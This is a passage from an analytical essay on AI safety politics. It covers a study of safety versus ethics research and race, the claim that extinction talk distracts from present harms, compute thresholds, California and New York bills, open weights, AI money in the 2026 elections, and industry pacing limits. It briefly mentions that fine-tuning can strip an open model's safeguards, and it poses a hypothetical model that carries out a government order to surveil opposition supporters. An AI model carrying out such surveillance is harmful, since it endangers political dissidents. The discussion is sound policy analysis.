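A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It kept borderline papers in ethics or safety. This first stage selected 8,374 papers. A later version of the model then removed those for which ethics or safety was only a side issue. For each of the remaining 6,408, it recorded the methods and evidence, any harm to people mentioned in the abstract, and how the paper treated race.

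| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Relies on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Uses data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draws on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Includes an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Papers naming Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |

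Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all accepted papers and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Across safety and ethics, 254 papers focus on race, and 55 percent of these appeared at three ethics conferences that account for 2.5 percent of the collection.

Silva and Oduro interpret these results using the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representing all of humanity. In their reading, the catastrophes that safety researchers worry about are the ones that would affect him. They conclude that whether a harm is called a "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed and little on how severe the harm is.

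The labels seem reliable enough for the main counts. Labels from a second model, built by another developer, matched the originals in 98 percent of cases on which papers to keep, and in 85 percent on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. One of the two authors then checked the disagreements on these and several other labels, and agreed with the original label in 73 percent of them. The interpretation is harder to defend because part of the result follows from the definitions.

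The study assigns research on social bias in language models to ethics unless a paper treats bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Silva and Oduro chose this rule to match the definition used in company frameworks, and they admit that it makes "race research is classified as ethics" partly true by construction. A broader definition would change the numbers a good deal. Silva and Oduro's model put only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, in a study of the two fields, in safety and about 10 percent in ethics.

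To get around the problem, they offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels: how often safety papers discuss race, which vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear. The first does depend on the labels, because most papers on racial bias are labeled as ethics before anyone counts the safety papers. The other two are better evidence. Across all classes, only 3 of the 254 race-focused abstracts describe racial harm in safety vocabulary.

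The contrast between 11 and 78 percent is less informative than it looks. The study defines ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so we should expect a high figure for ethics. Its coding rules also don't count "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as harms to people unless the abstract is more specific. A paper about stopping terrorists from using AI to cause mass casualties could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people.

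The model also read only titles and abstracts. A safety paper might test its method on several dialects but report the results only in the body. Silva and Oduro accept this limit and say that their figures describe what researchers in each field choose to put forward. They also regard 77 as a minimum, since the model missed abstracts that imply a community without naming it, such as those that mention "dark-skinned patients".

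Their most troubling finding, which does not depend on the size of any percentage, is that safety engineers could miss evidence of harm caused by safety methods. Several papers from 2020 to 2025 found that toxic language filters, hate speech detectors and alignment training harm racialised users, especially people who speak African American English. All of these papers use the vocabulary of ethics, so engineers who read only work labelled as safety could install such a filter and never learn whose ordinary speech it blocks.

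The same data offer little support for the idea that company frameworks determine what researchers publish. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Just one is about biological risk, which is near the top of most companies' lists of risks. More papers in the collection name Black communities than deal mainly with these four topics combined. Much of the missing work probably appears in company reports, workshops and preprints, which the study left out.

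Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such experiments suit small harms as well as large ones, which makes the absence of race from the papers harder to excuse.

### The distraction claim

The evidence so far shows that most frameworks and most safety abstracts leave out discrimination. Many critics go further and say that safety work draws attention or money away from such harms. That is true only if work on discrimination would have received more of either had safety been less prominent.

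The conference papers do not suggest that safety work displaced ethics work. While safety grew, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 4.6 to 6 percent. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety work, but the counts give no evidence of this.

Critics who make the stronger claim are usually concerned with politics. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who from 1953 answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies direct attention to future harms so that present ones look small. Government documents on AI from 2016 and 2021 never listed societal collapse as a risk. In September 2023, however, the European Commission's president, Ursula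 von der Leyen, repeated an industry-backed warning about extinction and moments later praised American companies' voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

His argument rests on the order of events. Von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker law for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind the United States, and he offers no comparison that would distinguish between these explanations. He also thinks the companies probably didn't plan the strategy together.

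Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe a moral panic in reverse. Authorities usually stir up fear of a marginal group, but here the sellers of AI stir up fear of their own product, which advertises its power. They say that the panic distracts the public from concrete harms and paralyses efforts to address them. Yet they also report that most Americans oppose new data centres and that governments from San Francisco to Thailand have paused construction. The talk of extinction does not seem to have distracted people who worry about their electricity and water.

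Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data to guard against picking convenient results afterwards.

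As intended, the extinction stories raised belief in AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, their readers even rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm, though this effect weakened in the third. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

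One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the drop fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

These experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. However, they tested only a single exposure, and they measured concern, which isn't limited in the way money is. A person can be very concerned about both kinds of harm, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limit and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the open questions.

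*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a later test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. Messages about existential risk are therefore unlikely to crowd others out of public debate, although they may work better on ministers and donors.

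The record of institutions is mixed. Wang (2024) notes in *Contesting AI Safety* that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the extinction debate, covered civil rights and job losses as well as biological security. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed protections of both kinds. The EU's AI Act survived the pressure that Kayser-Bril describes and still restricts facial recognition. Work on present harms also continued to attract funding at first. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give it more than $200 million.

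These cases don't show what would have happened if the extinction debate had never started. A convincing test would compare governments that took up the extinction warning with similar ones that did not, looking at hearings, staff and grants before and after the spring of 2023. There is good evidence against the distraction claim for individuals, but there will be no firm answer for institutions until someone does this test.

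### Safety on whose terms

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised a different objection in the journal Science. Their 2023 editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not deal with either the current or the potential dangers of advanced AI. Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on large models. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. One kind of work grew as another shrank, but that does not show that the money for safety research came from those teams.

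Lazar and Nelson wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions that use it. Suppose a welfare office buys a model that follows instructions perfectly and refuses every dangerous request. Claimants can still lose their income if officials tell the model to flag as many cases of fraud as possible and the office offers no appeal. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem. According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar later said that setting goals such as safety requires both technical work and an understanding of incentives and power.

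People can accept this criticism and still believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Commercial pressure and careless officials can also make a catastrophe more likely, so researchers who fear extinction have their own reasons to study institutions.

Wang compares two American texts to show how the definition of safety affects which harms count. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommended independent audits and treated discrimination as a safety matter. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either text without satisfying the other. Kamala Harris, then vice president, challenged the narrower definition at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

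Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that even with her wider definition, the speech still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". Adding discrimination to a list of safety risks can get systems tested for it, but the people who run the tests still decide what counts as passing.

### An agenda from rich countries

Most of the companies, donors and governments that set the safety agenda are in wealthy countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but questions whether it should come first. It argues that rich countries' focus on extinction encourages investment in a digital economy whose harms fall on formerly colonised peoples. Kenya, for example, had damaging misinformation campaigns before large language models existed, and cheap synthetic text could make such campaigns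 worse.

The same article says that the usual list of immediate harms does not describe the global South well either. Silva and Oduro's figures support this. Only 42 of their 4,226 ethics papers, or 1 percent, are mainly about the global South or decolonial perspectives, and another 58 are about labour, including the work of preparing data. A safety institute that adopted the priorities of AI ethics would still rarely start from the concerns of poorer countries, many of which also lack the capacity to test models themselves.

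Safety arguments can also serve a rich state's foreign policy. Wang cites American export controls on advanced chips, which are mostly about competition with China. People who fear what might happen if China "won" an AI race can also see the controls as a safety measure, because they limit who can build frontier systems. He warns that hostility between the two countries may increase the risk of catastrophe as much as the controls reduce it. A country that cannot buy the chips is worse off in either case, and it had no part in the decision.

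### Looking at the model and missing the money

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) apply the distraction argument to almost everyone who debates the details of AI, calling such debates "decoys". While critics argue about what a model can do or how biased it is, a small network of investors and companies gains control of chips, data centres, energy and labour. Large cloud companies used to just sign contracts with firms at every stage of production, but now they invest in those firms or buy them.

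AI companies first describe a dangerous superintelligence as inevitable, then present themselves as the people best placed to build it carefully. Outsiders respond with tests and technical proposals, which reassure the public and let companies advertise safer products. Meanwhile, the companies keep gathering capital and infrastructure.

Ethics work can also be a distraction. Vertesi and colleagues say that efforts to reduce bias or consult affected communities bring more people into a project whose main financial decisions they already have no control over.

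Safety and ethics work can leave ownership unchanged. The further claim that criticism strengthens the industry is difficult to test, because support, opposition and consultation can all be counted as helping it. A dispute over details would be a clear counterexample if it cost companies money or control. Local campaigns against data centres come close, because arguments about electricity and water have stopped some construction. These sources include no comparable results from arguments about a model's behaviour.

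### Extinction and whose estimates count

Safety advocates answer the question of whose harm matters by pointing out that extinction would kill everyone. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a 2023 interview that once humanity was extinct, other issues would "cease to even matter".

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) starts from a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price takes that as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could destroy the species. Critics would therefore need to be extraordinarily sure that extinction won't happen to set it aside, and he thinks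 they are nowhere near that sure.

The priority extinction should then receive depends heavily on its estimated probability. With eight billion people alive, a chance of one in 10 million corresponds to 800 expected deaths, and a chance of 5 percent, the typical answer in some surveys of AI researchers, to 400 million. A biased algorithm that decides which patients receive extra care could deserve more attention than extinction at the lower estimate, but very little else could compete with extinction at the higher one.

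Price concedes that such estimates are imprecise and come from experts' judgement, and he advises listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are". Critics question whether AI researchers are the right experts, because they know how models work but have not studied the armies, markets and governments that also affect the chance of a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro, citing Ahmed and colleagues, add that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. Vertesi and colleagues object that the job of managing existential risk has gone largely to the people who will suffer least from AI's other effects.

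This is a good argument for asking a wider range of people, but not for a lower estimate. Someone who has seen a government misuse a welfare algorithm might think a catastrophe more likely than a computer scientist does. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but that ranking is compatible with a 5 percent chance of disaster.

Precautions against extinction burden some people more than others, even if extinction itself would harm everyone. Export controls burden countries without their own chip industry, and clumsy safety filters burden people whose dialect they misclassify. Price wants regulators to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. His rule gives them a reason to take a small chance of extinction seriously, but no way to decide how to divide a budget or who should bear the burden of caution.

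## Whether safety rules favour the largest companies

Safety precautions cost companies money, and the same rule can burden one company far more than its rival. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out, and Andreessen applies the same idea when he warns of an AI cartel. Small firms may struggle to pay for compliance or get a licence, while large ones may write the standards that everyone else must meet. Limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may also remove free alternatives to the products that large companies sell.

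### One cost, two companies

Fixed costs, such as a flat evaluation fee, burden small firms the most. If a rule costs every developer $1 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork, a firm with $20 million in annual revenue spends 5 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $50 billion spends 0.002 percent.

Lawmakers can exempt firms with low revenue, or models that took little computing to train. California's current law uses both tests, with thresholds of $500 million in yearly revenue and 10^26 operations (the individual arithmetic steps in training). The table shows the $1 million as a share of revenue under each test.

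| Who must comply | $20M firm, small model | $20M firm, model of 2 × 10^26 | $50B firm, model of 2 × 10^26 | $50B firm, model of 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 5% | 5% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Revenue above $500M | 0 | 0 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Model above 10^26 operations | 0 | 5% | 0.002% | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.002% | 0 |

The revenue test protects start-ups completely, but a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue pays 0.2 percent of it, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion firm pays. That is unfair to mid-sized challengers, though a cost that small will rarely decide whether one survives.

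The computing test exempts most small firms because large training runs are expensive. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Renting it at $2 an hour would cost almost $140 million, so a firm with $20 million in revenue could cross the threshold only with investors' money. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, the same run would cost $35 million and more small firms would cross the threshold.

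### What 10^26 operations catches

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. This threshold may therefore miss them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes the later stages of training, and worries that such low figures undermine proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than that.

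Under California's law, a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains one model above the compute threshold, so Anthropic probably remains covered. But it must publish a safety report before releasing a model only if that model is itself above the threshold. Anthropic could legally release a Claude model below the threshold without a report, however capable the model was. An exemption meant for small firms may therefore cover most products of one of the largest AI companies.

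This is not evidence that Anthropic arranged the exemption. President Biden's executive order had already set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, when no public model was known to have reached it. Training methods have improved since. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and fall below the threshold the year after.

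A fixed computing threshold works less well over time, because cheaper chips bring more small firms above it and better methods let increasingly capable models stay below it. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, so capable models will take longer to fall below it, but it will cover more small firms. A law could instead cover every powerful model from any company with a very large research budget, which would exempt small firms but still include a large company that trains its models efficiently.

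### Three state bills

Two Californian bills and one from New York are a better test of the capture theory than arithmetic, because all three exempted small developers, and large companies supported or opposed each one.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed in weaker form, December 2025 |
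| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100M to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500M | Close to SB 53 in its final form; university research exempt |
| Main duties | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut the model down, no release at an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new frontier models and serious incidents | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours |
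| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost if a violation did harm, 30% for a repeat | $1M per violation | $1M, then $3M |

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 with the youth group Encode Justice and the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopolies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic first objected, then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this". Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, with fears for the state's "innovation economy", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes corporate control of AI. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

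Encode and the Californian arm of the Economic Security Project returned as sponsors of SB 53. Anthropic endorsed this bill, industry associations opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the result.

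Large companies mostly fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if safety rules mainly protect them from small rivals. Their opposition is strong evidence against the claim that this particular bill served them. It fits Stigler's theory better than it first appears to, though, because the bill exempted small rivals and so imposed costs on large companies without giving them a competitive advantage.

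The companies became friendlier to the bills as the duties shrank. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the RAISE Act's highest penalty is 0.006 percent of that revenue. Such a company can benefit from a mild law, since legislators who have just passed one may feel little need for another. SB 53 also gave Anthropic an advantage, because it had published a safety framework since 2023 and so had less new work to do than any large competitor that had not. This advantage came at the expense of other large companies and did not hurt start-ups.

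The safety groups had sponsored the stronger text, which industry opposition and two governors weakened. This evidence fits capture of the legislative process better than capture of the safety movement.

### Reporting duties and the business behind them

The requirements that survived in both states were mostly to publish and report. Chen, who is policy director at Data & Society, had predicted in 2023 that "safe AI" would produce standards and reporting requirements while leaving alone the surveillance of users and the decline of workers' power that make AI profitable. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of policing. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless violence. According to Murakawa, reformers then focused on modernising police procedure, which legitimised violence that followed the rules and helped fill American prisons.

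AI Now Institute adds that most safety work has been voluntary and led by industry. It cites the US AI Safety Institute's partnership with the data company Scale AI and its agreements with Anthropic. The agreements cover research and testing, so they show that the government relies on companies' expertise, but not that companies dictate the standard. SB 53 is a clearer example of companies setting their own standards, because each large developer writes its own framework and the state can fine it for breaking the promises in it. A company that makes vague promises therefore runs less legal risk than one that makes strict ones.

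Safety certificates could do more damage than incident reports. AI Now describes SB 813, a 2025 California proposal, as letting AI firms certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence when injured people sue. Chen's comparison with policing would fit such a law well, because it would remove a duty that companies now have. The comparison fits SB 53 less well. Federal reform gave the police legitimacy for the use of force, whereas a published incident report gives a company no new power over anyone and may help a journalist, a union or a plaintiff.

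Beyond requiring paperwork, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and sets out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, although the cluster depended on later funding.

Chen and AI Now would need to show that legislators might otherwise have taken on surveillance or workers' rights. AI Now's own account of events suggests that they would not have. In that account, the industry told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" but lobbied against SB 1047, a narrow safety bill, fifteen months later, and the Trump administration then attacked regulation of almost every kind. Politicians who thought SB 1047 was too hard on innovation were unlikely to pass a law against the industry's business model.

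Some in the field now call for more than disclosure. Anthropic (2026) says that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose fines and block dangerous deployments. If Congress enacted this, the right to decide on a release would pass from companies to the government. It would not address surveillance or the treatment of workers, so this part of Chen's criticism still applies.

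### Licences and central control

A licence is a stronger barrier than a fee, because an official can refuse it or take a year to grant it. A start-up may run out of money during a delay that an established company can survive. Licensing therefore comes closest to creating the cartel that Andreessen feared. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, recalls that for several months in 2023 people working on existential risk treated licences for training frontier models as the default policy. That August she helped organise two workshops on the idea, which concluded that it was not feasible at the time. None of the three state bills required a licence.

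Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, sees licensing as part of a wider tendency in AI safety towards "stasis", a term she borrows from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Stasis is an engineered world that prizes stability and control, in contrast to "dynamism", a world of constant discovery and competition. Toner finds stasis in the field's efforts to keep dangerous technology in few hands and in its long-unquestioned assumption that fewer leading AI projects, perhaps ideally just one, would be safer, though she does not think AI safety is inherently stasist. Most of the plans for "victory" she has heard involve a single project that builds AGI, and they postpone the question of what happens afterwards.

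There is a serious argument for having few projects: developers who are close to AGI but have not solved alignment could agree to slow down more easily if there were only three of them, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. Safety researchers also answer Toner that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead. She accepts this and counts AI takeover among the threats to a dynamic future, but argues that preventing a catastrophe by massively concentrating power would not count as success either.

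The disagreement depends on how many technologies are so dangerous that a single misuse would end civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing one to drawing a black ball from an urn, and suggested that only constant worldwide surveillance could deal with it. Toner replies that if such balls exist, we are probably doomed anyway. She thinks many dangers are more likely to be grey balls, whose outcome depends on how society handles them, and that the drawbacks of central control matter more in those cases.

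Toner prefers transparency, whistleblower protection, independent auditors and defensive technology. These give outsiders information and leave them free to act on it. SB 53 is closer to this list than to a licensing regime. AI Now's complaint and Toner's warning therefore conflict, because a law that only requires disclosure leaves the companies in charge of their business, but letting officials stop a release would give the state a power it could abuse.

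### The dispute over open-weight models

Toner also values open models because anyone can use, test and study them. She still wants developers to take some precautions before they release the weights of a frontier model. Those precautions matter because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them, and anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away. When a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can cut off a customer who misuses it.

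Limits on such releases would help companies that sell access to closed models, because a business that can run a free model on its own machines has less reason to pay Anthropic or OpenAI. McNamee suspected both companies of wanting a ban for this reason. But some very large companies support open models. On July 24, 2026, while Washington was weighing a ban on Chinese models, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter in favour of open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out the servers, so free models increase demand for what they sell.

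Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compares this letter with one that employees of leading developers published four days later, asking the US government to support an international slowdown. He expects both to lead to the same arrangement. Open models would spread AI through the whole economy, and the few companies at the frontier would become indispensable to writing the rules. His reading explains why neither letter discusses ownership, but he overlooks a difference that matters to everyone else. A hospital or a university in a poor country can adapt an open model without anyone's permission, which a ban would prevent.

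None of the three state laws or bills prohibited open weights. SB 1047 came closest to discouraging them, because a developer could have remained responsible for modified copies of its model. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer still controlled.

Anthropic's request for policies to curb "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, deserves the most suspicion. Anthropic presents them as a way to keep advanced AI from authoritarian states, but they would also protect the company from low-priced competition. Legislators should ask for evidence of the danger before adopting them.

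### Money in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 elections, AI companies and their investors spent money on both sides of the debate over regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave political groups more than $180 million before the vote. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but must disclose their donors.

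Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook instead of state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also large backers. By April the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

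Public First Action campaigns for stronger safeguards and supports three super PACs. It had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that the group spend none of it on elections. The donations can still help the group's election work indirectly, because when Anthropic pays for public education, the group can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

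Voters cannot find out who all those other donors are. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from donors Public First Action does not name, which is awkward for a group that lists transparency as its top issue. The criticism comes from a magazine whose main funder is the largest donor to safety work. Leading the Future names its donors, but its spending is hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an Intercept finding that the group routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

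A third group, Innovation Council Action, announced in March that it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group. A super PAC with the same website had closed, and the group's YouTube video had 15 views.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, had $19 million of support from groups that favour regulation, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him to prevent such regulation. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI, Fortune (2026) reports.

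After that the networks became cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

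AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Cryptocurrency groups supplied about two thirds of that money, so the results are weaker evidence about AI spending than about industry spending in general. High overall win rates also mean little, because AI and cryptocurrency groups back many candidates who are certain to win.

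The results weaken the idea that AI companies can buy the legislature they want. The money may still have had an effect, because a legislator who fears an $8 million campaign may drop a bill before the campaign starts. In Utah, that fear did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to abandon an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against the super PACs and won a seat in the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

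### Limits that companies set for themselves

Four weeks after the election, Altman and Brockman proposed a safety rule that would not need a legislature. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked developers to accept evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards worked. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's own capabilities grew. Brockman had spent the previous year financing the campaign against state regulation.

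OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, as a yardstick. Under his proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI to an agreed standard. The companies would thus choose the limits and judge their own compliance, and people outside them would have no vote.

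The choice of measure also affects which companies benefit from a limit. Perplexity measures only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that then teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A company already strong in reinforcement learning could keep improving its models after reaching a perplexity limit, while its rivals stalled. Kaplan, who works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

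An agreement among AI companies to delay new models could be profitable for them even if AI were harmless. Suppose four companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model that would mostly take customers from the other three. If all four agree to wait, together they save $40 billion, and their customers make do with the old models. A company's willingness to sign is therefore poor evidence that it thinks AI is dangerous.

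The effect on smaller developers would depend on the details. A limit just above the best current model would stop the leader and let others catch up. Requiring elaborate proof of safety would favour companies that already employ hundreds of safety researchers. If the companies decided together when to loosen the limit, a leader could refuse to agree until its own next model was ready.

The Sherman Act of 1890, an American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade. Amodei wrote in September that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman answered that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have since cited both remarks in a suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs have not proved that any agreement exists. According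 to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*, they argue that governments should make binding safety rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

The proposal could be sincere and still be a bad idea. OpenAI wrote in its own post that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and a limit that made AI safer would do so by restraining that competition. A public agency could impose the same limit without an exemption. The agency, rather than the companies, would choose how to measure the limit, inspect the evidence and decide when to loosen the rule. The companies would still save the $40 billion, and they would have no reason to meet and discuss one another's plans.

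## Who gains when AI systems obey their operators

A government whose public agency can hold back a model may also want to use that model. How it could do so depends partly on whom the model obeys. Safety research has made models better at following instructions, which adds to the power of whoever instructs them.

### One order, three kinds of alignment

A developer can train a model to do what its operator wants, where the operator is the business or agency that runs the model and sets its task. The developer can instead train the model on written principles that limit what operators may ask for. It could also use values that a wider public has chosen, for example through a legislature or a citizens' assembly. Most commercial models follow the operator within limits that the developer has written.

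A government could order a model to read the messages, travel records and bank payments of opposition politicians, and to list the supporters most likely to inform on them.

| Model aligned to | What it does with the order | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Its operator | Carries it out | The officials who give the instructions |
| The developer's principles | Refuses, if the principles forbid such surveillance | The developer, which can rewrite the principles or grant exceptions |
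| Values chosen by the public | Refuses, if the public chose to forbid it | The people who took part in the choice |

A government might order an AI model to list opposition supporters. A model that carries out the order may do perfectly on technical tests, getting no names wrong, leaking nothing and stopping when an official tells it to. If the developer refused to allow this use, it would protect the opposition, but a private company would also be deciding what a government may do. The same company could refuse to help tax inspectors examine its own investors.

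Aligning AI to public values could fail too, because a majority may want the police to watch an unpopular minority. Those values would reliably protect the opposition only if they included rights that neither the majority nor the government of the day could suspend. Even so, a government with its own copy of an open-weight model can train away the refusals, leaving a model aligned to its operator.

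In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no technical advance in safety or alignment is good for humanity in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. A model that obeys its user can help that user build a dangerous AI system. Critch also rejected the common division between safety research, which is supposed to protect people, and capability research, which brings powerful AI closer. When researchers find a better way to make a model do what people want, companies almost immediately use it to sell products and speed up their own programmers. He offered no simple test for good research and advised researchers to work out how companies and governments would use their results.

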